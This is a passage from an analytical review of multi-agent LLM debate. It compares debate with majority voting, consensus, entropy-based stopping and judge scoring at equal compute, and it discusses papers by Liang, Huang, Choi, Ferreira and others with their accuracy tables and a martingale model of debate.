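| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude from the smaller model that voting is better for reasoning, by 13.2% on average, and consensus is better for knowledge, by 2.8%. The first figure is misleading because the murder mysteries contribute twice as much to it as any other set, and they explain in their appendix that the smaller model failed to follow the prompt there when it answered alone or under consensus. The larger model followed the prompt, and the gap disappeared. On StrategyQA there was hardly a gap to begin with.

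On the remaining dataset, SQuAD 2.0, voting was about 13 points ahead with both models. Its questions ask for a phrase from a passage, but some have no answer there. With the small model, consensus did better on the unanswerable questions and worse on the others. Perhaps agents trying to reach consensus agree too easily that the passage has no answer, though the researchers didn't test this.

Voting took 3.38 rounds on average and consensus took 1.42, so some of the differences between them may come from how long the agents debated. Consensus seems to be an efficient choice for multiple-choice knowledge questions but a poor one for finding a phrase in a text. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024), a master's thesis that also tested a deciding judge, classes both the judge and voting as better suited to logic tasks.

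On StrategyQA, changing the answers that agents had to choose from affected accuracy more than most changes to the decision rule. When every agent drafted an answer before reading the others', accuracy rose by 3.3 points on average. When the agents then saw only each other's previous solutions, with no conversation, it rose by 7.4 points. Their answers also became less alike, which should raise c. But telling agents to be critical made the answers just as varied and raised accuracy by only 1.1 points, so variety isn't enough by itself.

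Some systems combine several rules. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, four agents start from opposing verdicts on whether a summary is faithful, and the debate ends if they all agree within three rounds. Otherwise, several judges each read the arguments in a different order and vote. The researchers also ran three such debates in parallel on the same summary and compared counting one vote per debate with counting one vote per agent. The two methods can give different results. Suppose the agents split evenly in two debates and the judges in both call the summary faithful, while all four agents in the third call it unfaithful. Counting by debate gives "faithful" by two to one, but counting by agent gives "unfaithful" by eight to four.

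The two counts differed by at most 1.3 points on any of four sets of summaries. Running three debates instead of one improved results by about two to four points on three of the sets and worsened them slightly on the fourth. The task suits voting because there are only two possible verdicts and the opposing roles guarantee that an agent argues for each.

### Confidence, entropy and scored arguments

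A simple vote count ignores how sure each agent is and how the dissenters are split. Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, tested rules that use this information in debates among three, five or seven agents, lasting up to five rounds. Under their confidence rule, each agent rates its answer from 1 to 5 in every round, and the answer with the highest average rating wins.

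They also introduced a rule that stops the debate when *stance entropy*, a measure of how scattered the answers are, falls low enough. If pᵢ is the share of agents who give answer i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

It is zero when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum, H_max, when the agents are spread evenly over all the options. With n agents, the debate stops and the most popular answer wins once H falls below

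θ = H_max(1 − e^(−0.14n)).

The researchers chose 0.14 by trying values on a separate set of questions. With four options, H_max is log₂ 4 = 2. The threshold for three agents is then 0.69, so only unanimity ends the debate, because a two-to-one split has an entropy of 0.92. The threshold for seven agents is 1.25, so a 4–3 split (entropy 0.99) ends the debate but a 4–2–1 split (1.38) doesn't, although the leading answer has four votes in both. With ten options, the threshold for seven agents is 2.08, and even a 3–2–2 split (1.56) ends the debate.

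That leniency saves tokens when there are many options. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten, seven copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, used an average of 3,150 tokens per question under the entropy rule, with 45.0% accuracy. They used 4,801 tokens under a simple majority (43.2%), 6,727 under unanimity (43.0%) and 9,953 under the confidence rule, which never stops early (42.4%). With 100 questions and five runs per setting, differences in accuracy this small are weak evidence that entropy picks better answers, but the token saving is clear. On the yes-or-no questions, a simple majority generally did about as well as anything more elaborate.

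Bilgin and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, score the arguments. If all the debaters agreed after the first round, that answer stood. Otherwise the judge marked each argument from 0 to 5 on eight qualities, such as clarity, evidence and handling of counterarguments. The program averaged the marks of the agents behind each answer, so one debater with a good argument could beat several with poor ones. If the same answer led after a second round, it won, and if not, the program fell back on a majority. With three debaters, accuracy on MMLU was:

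| Debaters | Majority ends the debate | GPT-5-mini scores the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 60.4 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.2 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.2 | 91.2 |

Scoring produced a large gain only with the weakest debaters, and it added nothing when the debaters ran on the same model as the judge. The researchers attribute the improvement for small models to the strength of the judge, so it is weak evidence that scoring arguments helps in general.

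GPT-5-mini scored 90.8% on these questions when it answered them alone. When it judged Phi-4-mini's debates, it could return only an answer that a debater had given, was not shown debates that began in agreement, and graded mostly the quality of the argument. Anyone who can afford GPT-5-mini would get far more correct answers by asking it the questions directly.

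## What the comparisons show at equal cost

A debate takes at least three model calls, which could instead be used for a simpler method, such as sampling several answers and taking a vote. An *equal-budget comparison* gives debate and the alternative method the same number of model calls or tokens. Without one, debate may beat a single answer only because it used more computation.

### The original results

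Liang and colleagues tested translation on 1,000 Chinese sentences of three kinds. In 200 of them, such as the one about the enemy division, a word is ambiguous. In another 450, the grammar allows two readings and common sense has to decide. One such sentence can mean that someone is performing an operation or undergoing one, and the likelier reading depends on whether that person is a healthy doctor or a dying patient. In the last 350, the rest of the sentence settles the meaning, for instance whether China gave or received aid after an earthquake. Three professional translators rated the results from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them:

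| Method | Ambiguous word | Common sense decides | Context decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, one answer | 3.14 | 3.43 | 3.57 |
| Best of four samples | 3.16 | 3.46 | 3.58 |
| Self-reflection | 3.43 | 3.46 | 3.63 |
| Debate | 3.78 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| GPT-4, one answer | 3.41 | 3.63 | 3.65 |

Debate's lead over self-reflection was 0.35 points on ambiguous words, but only 0.04 on sentences where context determines the meaning. Debate also reduced the ambiguity error rate reported earlier by about one-seventh compared with self-reflection. Liang and colleagues emphasise that GPT-3.5-Turbo with debate surpassed GPT-4, a much stronger model. In the human ratings, this advantage over GPT-4 is clear only for ambiguous words, and both scored 82.0 on those same sentences on COMET, the automatic measure.

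The row for the best of four samples comes closest to an equal-budget comparison. Most debates ended after one round, or three calls, so debate won with fewer calls than sampling. This is the best evidence for the original method, but sampling was at a disadvantage because an automatic tool picked the best sample, and such tools often miss a difference of one or two words. The ratings don't show whether all four samples contained the literal mistake or the tool rejected a good one.

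On the 200 trick arithmetic questions, the scores were:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens generated, relative to chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, direct answer | 26.0 | not reported |
| Chain of thought | 28.0 | 1.00 |
| Self-reflection | 27.5 | 1.83 |
| Self-consistency | 29.5 | not reported |
| Debate | 37.0 | 2.46 |
| GPT-4 | 51.0 | not reported |

Debate's lead over self-consistency is 15 questions. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

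√(0.37 × 0.63 / 200 + 0.295 × 0.705 / 200) ≈ 0.047,

so the lead of 0.075 is about 1.6 standard errors, short of the two or so that researchers usually ask for. Both methods answered the same questions, and a paired analysis would probably give a stronger result, but it would need the answers question by question. The lead over self-reflection is about two standard errors.

Debate probably had no compute advantage in this comparison, since it generated about as many tokens as two or three ordinary answers, and a vote needs at least three samples to be useful. But the paper doesn't give the number of samples or the temperature for self-consistency. If the temperature was zero, as the paper states for its experiments in general, a vote would have added almost nothing. We therefore can't tell how strong the self-consistency baseline was.

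Liang and colleagues also found that debate helped on more ordinary questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, debate scored 73.8% and chain of thought scored 70.2%. On simple addition and subtraction problems, they scored 92.1% and 87.3%. Debate gained between 1.6 and 8.8 points on three sets of logic and reasoning puzzles, while self-reflection gained at most 2.1 points on any of the five sets. These tests did not include self-consistency, which is the most important comparison.

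### Why the number of samples has to match

A majority vote can become more accurate with more samples, even if each is generated independently. If a question has two possible answers and each sample has a 60% chance of being right, a vote among three samples is right 64.8% of the time, and a vote among nine is right 73.3% of the time. On questions the model usually gets wrong, adding samples makes the vote less accurate. When a debate that uses nine responses is compared with a vote among three, a gain attributed to debate might also have come from adding six samples to the vote.

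Du and colleagues had made roughly this comparison for peer debate, on 100 problems from GSM8K. Huang and colleagues repeated it with the same prompts on all 1,319 and matched the number of responses. Three copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo answered separately and then revised their answers twice, which makes nine responses in all. A single answer scored 76.7%, and the other scores were:

| Responses | Peer debate | Vote among independent answers |
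|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5 |
| 6 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| 9 | 83.0 | 88.2 |

Debate scored 0.5 points higher than a vote among the three initial answers, but it used six more responses. Adding six more votes to those three answers instead raised the score by 5.7 points. The 5.2-point difference between debate and the larger vote is nearly four standard errors on a test of this size. Huang and colleagues conclude that peer debate is better seen as a way to reach consistency between answers than as critique, and that the models do the counting less well than a program would.

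This also makes Liang and colleagues' gain on GSM8K look less impressive. Their affirmative–negative debate raised the score by 3.6 points, while a majority vote over three responses raised it by 5.8 in Huang and colleagues' test, apparently with the same version of GPT-3.5-Turbo. The comparison is only rough because the prompts and starting scores differed.

### Affirmative–negative debate against one chain of thought

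Most equal-budget tests use peer debate. The most direct evidence on Liang and colleagues' own method comes from *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), in which Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested it, under the name Multi-Persona, alongside other debate methods. In one of these, a critic and a scientist join the discussion. In another, AgentVerse, an agent first reads the question and decides what kinds of agents to recruit.

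Zhang and colleagues compared Multi-Persona debate with a single chain of thought in 36 settings, each pairing a model with a set of questions. Debate had no statistically significant wins, 8 ties and 28 losses. With GPT-4o-mini on the MATH competition problems, it scored 51.87%, against 72.87% for chain of thought. Debate takes at least three calls and chain of thought takes one, so debate had the larger budget in every setting. Giving both the same budget could only have made debate look worse.

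The debates may have lost 21 points by overturning right answers. If the affirmative side opened with the right answer as often as chain of thought did, the debates must have overturned about 29% of those right answers, or more if they also corrected some wrong ones. Alternatively, the opening answers may already have been less accurate than chain of thought's. Liang and colleagues' prompt asks the affirmative side to express its viewpoints rather than to reason step by step, and a debater that states an answer too early may do badly on competition mathematics before the other side objects. The accuracy of the opening answers would show which explanation is right.

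The result fits the earlier point that a compulsory opponent does more harm the more often the first answer is right. It also agrees with Smit and colleagues' finding that the method's final answers were worse on average than its opening ones. It is harder to reconcile with Liang and colleagues' gains on simple addition and subtraction, where chain of thought was already right 87% of the time. Differences in implementation could explain some of this discrepancy, especially in how the program stops the debate and extracts the judge's verdict. Still, two other groups tried the method on ordinary questions, and neither reproduced Liang and colleagues' gains.

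A more recent study supports the same conclusion, though less specifically. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter Pangu model to compare a debate between an affirmative and a negative side, with a judge, against peer debate, reflection and a scheme in which one agent plans and another carries out the plan. The judge reads the transcript only after a fixed number of rebuttals, so this version lacks the adaptive break. They conclude that more elaborate procedures don't consistently improve reasoning.

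These comparisons do not overturn the original results on trick questions and ambiguous words. The original tests are small, but the later ones mostly use questions on which a model's first answer is reasonably likely to be right.

### Peer debate against nine votes

For peer debate there is now much more data. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran 23 open models from eleven developers, from 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. Three copies of a model answered and then revised twice, as in Huang and colleagues' test, and the rival was a vote among nine independent answers from the same model. Each model answered 100 questions of each kind. Average accuracy, in per cent, was:

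| Questions | One agent | Nine votes | Debate | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 90.6 | 91.5 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 88.5 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.8 | 76.5 | 75.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 80.6 | 78.3 | 73.9 |
| Average | 80.4 | 84.8 | 84.4 | 81.9 |

On average, debate scored 4.0 points higher than one agent and 0.4 points lower than nine votes. Only the gap on CommonsenseQA, 2.3 points in favour of voting, was larger than chance would explain. Debate and voting therefore tied overall on the smaller and newer models in this test, whereas Huang and colleagues found that debate lost by a large margin with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

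According to the appendix, the single agent got its own prompt in the later rounds, asking it to double-check its answer. If the scores in the single-agent column come from those rounds, they measure something closer to self-reflection than a plain answer. That would help explain why Llama 3.2 3B scored 17% on MMLU alone, below the 25% expected from guessing, and 49% in debate. It would also mean that debate's lead over a single agent comes partly from the damage self-reflection does.

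The researchers had expected debate to work better among agents who think differently. For the last column, they wrote 50 eccentric personas, including a Zen master who speaks in koans and a contrarian who always argues against the majority, and gave each model the three that differed most in its internal representation. Accuracy fell. It fell further with the three most similar personas, by 4.3 points on GSM8K and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA compared with debate without personas. Playing a character therefore caused the harm, and variety offset a little of it. The penalty was smaller for more capable models.

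This is some reason to worry about assigned roles in general, but I would not extend it to affirmative–negative debate. "You disagree with the affirmative side's points" is an instruction about the task, whereas a pirate captain persona requires the model to answer school mathematics in character.

Ferreira and colleagues also used each method to write biographies and checked the claims against reference articles. Among the claims the judges could verify, 55.6% were right after debate and 64.6% with nine independent drafts. Much of that lead may be an artefact, because the researchers pooled claims from all nine independent drafts but from only three drafts after debate, and an occasional terrible draft lowers accuracy less in a larger pool.

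### Where the benefit of debate comes from

Debate does correct mistakes. In Ferreira and colleagues' transcripts, agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right one to a wrong one in 4.0%. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. Ten teams that mixed different models averaged 84.6% when they voted before reading each other's answers. They averaged 87.2% after one exchange, then 87.4%, 87.5% and 87.0% after two, three and four. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy peaked at 81.0% after the first exchange and fell to 78.6% by the fourth.

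That first exchange added 2.6 points, but it also raised the number of responses each team had written from three to six, so it was not a gain for the same amount of computation. Still, the result gives anyone running a peer debate a good reason to stop after one exchange.

### Two ways to get the comparison wrong

Debate and voting nearly tied only after Ferreira and colleagues enlarged the models' *context windows*, the number of tokens a model can process at once. A debate transcript grows with every round, and five of the models wrote such long reasoning that the transcript filled the window and left no room for a final answer. The scoring program marked these missing answers wrong. Debate trailed voting by 1.84 points with the original windows and by 0.06 with the larger ones. In one extreme case, Qwen3.5-27B scored 24% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with a 16,000-token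 window and 82% with a 131,000-token one.

The opposite fault made debate look better than it was on GPQA, where it at first led voting by 3.2 points across all 23 models. Eight reasoning models had been limited to 4,096 tokens per response, which cut off many of the independent answers before they reached a conclusion. The limit hurt debate less because agents could start from each other's answers in later rounds. With a limit of 40,960 tokens, debate scored 54.3% and voting 54.9%.

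The researchers describe this second correction only for GPQA, and other results still look suspicious. On MMLU-Pro, nine votes from Qwen3.5-9B scored 61%, compared with 72% for a single agent. Voting rarely lowers accuracy that much, so the limit may have been cutting off answers there too. Debate between copies of Qwen3.5-27B scored 53% on the same questions, compared with 78% for one agent, which looks like the overflow problem again. Older comparisons with reasoning models are also suspect unless their researchers report how many responses were empty.

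### Mixing different models

Zhang and colleagues found one change that improved debate: running the agents on different models. This is plausible, because a different model may not share the first one's mistakes. But they measured the improvement against the average of the two models, which is easier to beat than the better model. If one model gets 90% right and the other 70%, a mixed debate that scores 85% beats their average of 80% but is still worse than using the better model alone. They also left Multi-Persona, Liang and colleagues' method, out of this test, so it doesn't show that mixing models would make that method work.

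Ferreira and colleagues ran a fairer comparison, in which the same mix of models either debated or voted. Each of 80 teams of three different models held three rounds of debate or voted over nine independent answers, three from each model. Debate scored 88.4% and voting 89.4%. The gap of 1.04 points is small but clearly more than chance (95% interval 0.52 to 1.61), and it was 0.93 points when they repeated the test on other questions. Weighting the votes by how well each model did alone widened the gap to 1.35 points.

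Mixing models helped weak teams. In 19 cases, a debating team beat its best member by at least ten points. In those cases, voting among the same models helped even more, adding 16.4 points on average, compared with 13.5 for debate. The gain came from asking several models, and discussion slightly reduced it.

### What counts as the same cost

A debate with nine responses costs more than a vote over nine independent answers, because debaters also have to read each other's responses. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests, the two methods wrote about the same number of tokens, but the debate prompts contained roughly ten times as many. In total, debate used 3.4 times as many tokens and took 1.6 times as long. If reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, these figures imply that a debate costs very roughly 1.7 times as much as the vote. Debate is therefore less cost-effective when the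 two methods are equally accurate at nine responses each.

The exception is GPQA with the higher token limit, where debate tied with voting but generated only about 0.6 times as many tokens, because agents that had read the others' answers finished sooner. On questions that need very long reasoning, starting from another agent's work can shorten it.

*Think More or Read More?* (2026) states the trade-off as a small theorem. Suppose each agent has a fixed number of tokens for reading and writing together. In a debate among n agents, each must read n − 1 messages of m tokens, which leaves it (n − 1)m fewer tokens for its own reasoning than an agent that answers alone. If longer reasoning never lowers accuracy, a vote among independent agents does at least as well as the debate. Debate can do better only if reading the others' messages raises an agent's *ceiling*, the limit on its accuracy however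 long it reasons.

The theorem is useful mainly for identifying what debate must provide. It doesn't show that the lost tokens matter much. If Kang and colleagues are right that reasoning models write a lot of text after their first answer with little effect, an agent could omit some of that text with almost no loss.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested more directly whether debate improves on self-reflection. They gave ten copies of a small model two chances to revise their answers. In one version, each copy read shortened arguments from the other nine. In the second, each copy got the same kind of prompt but saw only its own previous answer. Both versions ended in a vote. The questions were school mathematics problems with awkwardly large numbers, and multiple-choice questions on subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

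Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-reflection and was not more accurate with any of the three models. The evidence is solid for Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 1,017 of the mathematics problems. The other two models answered only 100 questions from each set, which gives a margin of error of nearly ten points, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. Self-reflection also benefited from a final vote among ten copies, whereas Liang and colleagues criticised a single model reviewing its own answer without a vote.

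### Where debate came out ahead

The most prominent result favouring debate at equal compute comes from *MADIAVE* (Huang and Caragea, 2025). The task was to infer unstated properties of products, such as the neckline of a dress or the shape of a piece of jewellery, from a photograph and a title. Two copies of GPT-4o debated for five rounds, using ten calls, and were compared with a vote among ten independent answers. On 1,610 products, debate scored 87.91%, voting 86.69% and a single answer 85.68%.

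However, the paper reports scores after two, three, four and five rounds, and in each of the five product categories the figure behind the 87.91% equals the best of these scores. For footwear that is the score after round two, for household goods round three, and for clothing round five. Somebody who had to fix the number of rounds in advance could not have got this result. The overall score after five rounds was 86.83%, which is 0.14 points, or two products, ahead of voting.

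Debate scored 87.42% after two rounds, which take only four calls. This suggests that a short debate can match a vote among ten on this task. But the lead of 0.73 points could easily be due to chance, and two rounds was the best of the settings tested. The paper also doesn't report a vote among four, which might have done as well as a vote among ten. I'd count *MADIAVE* as a tie in which debate may have used less compute, which is still a better result than debate gets in most of these comparisons.

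Ferreira and colleagues found two exceptions. Teams made up only of strong models scored 0.44 points higher with debate than with voting, and one kind of five-agent team scored 2.8 points higher on MMLU. Both differences were statistically significant at the usual threshold, but they were two of dozens of comparisons, and about one in twenty would meet that threshold by chance even if debate and voting performed equally well.

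Debate might also be worth its cost on some questions and not on others. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, allowed each method at most 960 generated tokens per question. They compared one answer, three votes, and a debate of seven short calls that ends with a moderator's verdict. MuSiQue, one of their two sets, has questions that require combining facts from several passages. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

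| Model and questions | One answer | Three votes | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MuSiQue | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B, MuSiQue | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM8K | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 |

Debate won only once, on MuSiQue, and that comparison wasn't really equal because debates typically used between 400 and 500 tokens, while three votes used about a hundred or fewer. On GSM8K, the 192-token limit for an opening speech was probably too tight for some calculations. The low score for Ministral's votes also seems to be due to the set-up, and the researchers attribute it to an unsuitable temperature.

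On Llama's 300 MuSiQue questions, debate produced a net gain only where all three votes were different. On those 74 questions, it corrected 16 wrong answers and spoiled 2 right ones. On the other 226, it corrected 31 and spoiled 35. Debate corrected about 26% of the wrong answers in both groups, but it had few right answers to spoil in the first group because voting had found only about 12.

That suggests a cheap rule, which is to take three votes and hold a debate only if no two agree. Hu and colleagues found that the rule scored 45.0% with Llama and 50.7% with Ministral, 1.3 and 1.7 points above the best single method for each. Neither gain is statistically significant. The rule also misses most of the questions where debate would have helped, because 31 of Llama's 47 corrections came when at least two votes had agreed. (The abstract attributes this 66% to unanimous votes, but by the paper's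 own table only 17 of the 47 were unanimous.)

If a program could perfectly predict whether voting or debate would get each question right, Llama would score 56.0%, more than twelve points above either method alone. Some of that gain is luck, since two random attempts will score higher than one if the correct answer is always chosen when either attempt finds it. But debate could still be useful on selected questions even if it ties or loses overall.

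### Frontier reasoning models

As of 2026, no one appears to have published an equal-budget test of debate on a frontier reasoning model. The larger tests use small open models, and Zhang and colleagues' MATH figure comes from GPT-4o-mini, which is now old.

Ferreira and colleagues justify using small models by arguing that debate can't improve a frontier model that already scores near the top of a benchmark. That is true of GSM8K, but frontier models could still be tested on tasks they fail. Generating nine long responses per question on those tasks would be expensive, however.

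The few results for reasoning models are mixed. Huang and Caragea found that two rounds of debate raised OpenAI's o1 from 86.27% to 87.52% on product properties, but they did not compare debate with voting. Bertalanič and Fortuna saw a gain on multiple-choice questions in a small test with Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode. In Ferreira and colleagues' results for individual models, the better method depended on the model family. Across GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, debate scored higher than nine votes in eight of the nine comparisons for the three Qwen3.5 models. For two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, voting scored higher in five of six comparisons and tied in the other.

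In five of the nine Qwen3.5 comparisons, the votes also scored below a single agent, as they did on MMLU-Pro. The Qwen3.5 results are therefore more likely due to a problem with the votes than to debate becoming worthwhile as models improve.

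## Why exchanging arguments can add nothing or do harm

A peer debate begins with every copy of the model answering alone, and a program could take a vote at that point and stop. Comparing this early vote with the vote at the end of the debate shows what the exchange of arguments adds. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, made the comparison with five copies of a small model and seven sets of questions, ranging from sums to formal logic. In a full debate every copy read all the others' answers, and in a sparse one it read only some of them. In a centralised debate one agent combined the answers and wrote the update. Average accuracy, in per cent, was:

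| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Early vote, no debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Full debate, 2 rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Full debate, 5 rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Sparse debate, 2 rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Sparse debate, 5 rounds | 71.6 | 67.5 |
| Centralised debate, 2 rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |
| Centralised debate, 5 rounds | 66.7 | 56.7 |

The early vote had the best average with both models, although the debates went on to generate many more responses. Longer debates usually did worse than shorter ones.

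For Qwen, a set of 100 sums accounts for the whole gap between the early vote and two rounds of full debate. The early vote got 99% of the sums right and the later vote 76%, while on the other six sets the early vote averaged 73.2% and the later vote 73.4%. Bad arguments may not have caused the drop on the sums. After two rounds, the average copy of Qwen got only 49% of the sums right, yet the vote got 76%, so the wrong answers must have been scattered or missing rather than copied from one another. The limit of 512 tokens per response may have cut some answers off. Without the sums, Llama's early vote is still 2.5 points ahead.

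Choi and colleagues show that the way a program extracts answers can change whether debate or voting scores higher. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, debate beat the vote by 75.3% to 67.0% under the extraction rules from Du and colleagues' work. When each copy had to put its final answer in a fixed format, the vote won by 94.0% to 88.7%. Some of the early enthusiasm for peer debate may therefore rest on correct answers that the extraction program missed. With GPT-4 and the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the early vote and full debate differed by about a point or less on every set tested.

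### Why counting answers changes nothing on average

Choi and colleagues explain their result with a mathematical model of a debater. Each copy has a *belief weight* for every possible answer and gives each answer with probability equal to its share of the total weight. A copy with weights (3, 2) for the right answer and a wrong one therefore answers correctly with probability 3/5. (Formally, the copy draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these weights, then draws its answer from them, but the chance of any single answer is the same.) After each round, the copy adds one to an answer's weight for every copy that gave that answer, itself included.

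Let w be the weight on the right answer and W the total weight, so that the copy's belief in the right answer is p = w/W. If it reads n answers and r of them are right, its new belief is

p′ = (w + r) / (W + n).

Suppose all the copies start with the same weights. Each of the n answers is then right with probability p, so the expected value of r is np. Since w = pW, the expected new belief is

E[p′] = (pW + np) / (W + n) = p.

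All the copies have now read the same n answers, so they still share the same weights, and the same argument applies in the next round. A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value.

With weights (3, 2) and five answers to read, the possibilities are:

| Right answers among the five | Chance | New belief in the right answer | Chance that the next vote is right |
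|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3 | 16.3% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.4 | 31.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.5 | 50.0% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.6 | 68.3% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.7 | 83.7% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.8 | 94.2% |

If four answers are right, the belief rises to 0.7, and if two are right, it falls to 0.5. The average of the possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly the starting belief of 0.6. An individual debate can still move the belief far towards or away from the truth.

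The theorem covers only single copies, but the last column suggests that an exchange makes the majority vote slightly worse. With five copies that each have a belief of 0.6, the majority is right 68.3% of the time before they read each other's answers and 66.7% of the time, on average, after one exchange. By then the copies have all absorbed the same five answers, so a misleading sample misleads all of them.

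A second theorem explains why voting does well. As long as the right answer is the single most likely one, a vote among enough independent copies will almost certainly produce it, even if each copy is right less than half the time. With four options and a lead of 20 percentage points for the right answer, the guarantee applies only above 100 copies.

The martingale result depends on the assumption that copies count answers without weighing the reasons for them. In the mathematical model, a response that exposes an arithmetic mistake adds one to its answer's weight, just as a lucky guess does. The theorem therefore excludes by assumption the benefit that debate is supposed to bring, so it cannot show that real models fail to get it.

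It also covers only peer debate, where the copies answer at the same time. Liang and colleagues' negative side has instructions to reject the opening answer, so what it says is not a random draw from a shared belief, and their judge doesn't settle the matter by counting. (The model does cover a copy that reads nothing but its own last answer, and predicts that self-reflection changes nothing on average either.)

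Choi and colleagues checked the prediction by tracking the average accuracy of single copies through five rounds of full debate. They describe the curves as essentially flat, and many are. Qwen's accuracy on CommonsenseQA stayed between 82.3% and 83.4%. But on formal logic it fell in every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%. The curves also seem to begin after the first exchange. Qwen got 81.4% of the sums right when it answered alone, but its curve for them starts at 54.0%, so most of the drop probably happened before the rounds the curve shows.

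Debates can also depart from the martingale by raising accuracy, since Ferreira and colleagues found that agents corrected more answers than they spoiled. The theorem is most useful as a baseline, because if accuracy rises or falls steadily during a debate, the copies must be doing something other than counting answers.

### Making right answers count for more

In this model, average accuracy can improve only if right answers get more weight than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues first tried to do this with an answer key. Once a copy gave the right answer, the program kept that answer for the remaining rounds. After five rounds of full debate, Qwen's average accuracy reached 82.9%, well above that of the early vote. This result is an upper limit because it depends on the answer key, and a user who had the key wouldn't need the debate.

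The two usable versions use the majority answer in place of the right one. In one, a copy keeps its answer if it matched the last round's majority. In the other, a copy adopts the majority answer with 30% probability. Both raised the average of a two-round debate from 73.3% to about 76.3%, still short of the 76.9% from the early vote. Both rules push the copies towards the majority, so a result close to that of a majority vote isn't surprising.

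Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, use confidence instead. Each copy states a confidence from 0 to 10 with its answer, and the others learn to take it into account. In the worked example, suppose that three of the five answers are right, which is the average case. If right answers count double, the new belief is (3 + 6) / (5 + 6 + 2) = 0.69 instead of 0.6. If all answers have the same confidence, the belief stays at 0.6, and if wrong answers count double, it falls to (3 + 3) / (5 + 3 + 4) = 0.5. Zhu and colleagues prove more generally that expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round as long as more confident answers are more often right.

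Asking a model to rate its confidence isn't enough to get an informative rating. When Bertalanič and Fortuna had three small models rate their confidence out of 100 on mathematics problems, between 78.5% and 95.6% of the first ratings were exactly 100. Debate made the ratings even less informative. On hard multiple-choice questions, Qwen's confidence was 4.2 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones after self-reflection, but only 1.4 points higher after debate.

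Zhu and colleagues therefore trained their models with reinforcement learning. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the reward is proportional to

z log q + (1 − z) log(1 − q).

The penalty for stating a confidence of 0.9 is 0.11 when the answer is right and 2.30 when it is wrong. If an answer is right 70% of the time, stating 0.7 gives the lowest average penalty. An additional reward for correct answers trains the copies to use each other's ratings.

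The trained debaters usually beat a vote among five untrained copies. On MMLU, they scored 76.9% against 76.4% with Qwen and 72.0% against 71.1% with Llama. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that were not in the training data, they scored 35.0% against 33.5% with Qwen and 35.2% against 29.0% with Llama.

But training may have made the models better at answering questions, so a fairer comparison would be with a vote among the *trained* copies. Zhu and colleagues also trained copies to work out the best answer from a set of responses, without rewarding accurate confidence. Starting from the same kind of varied answers, these Llama copies scored 35.0% on GPQA and those with the confidence reward scored 35.2%, which raises the suspicion that the confidence reward added little. With Qwen on GSM8K, though, the copies with the confidence reward scored nearly four points higher (93.2%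 against 89.3%).

### Following the majority

Real models may give the majority more weight than counting would justify. The experiment by Bertalanič and Fortuna from the previous section can help to show whether they do. Besides debate and self-reflection, it had a third condition in which the ten copies read arguments about unrelated questions. This control keeps the long prompt and the request to revise but removes anything relevant from the arguments. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

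| Model and questions | One answer | Debate | Unrelated arguments | Own answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B, mathematics | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B, multiple choice | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
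| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

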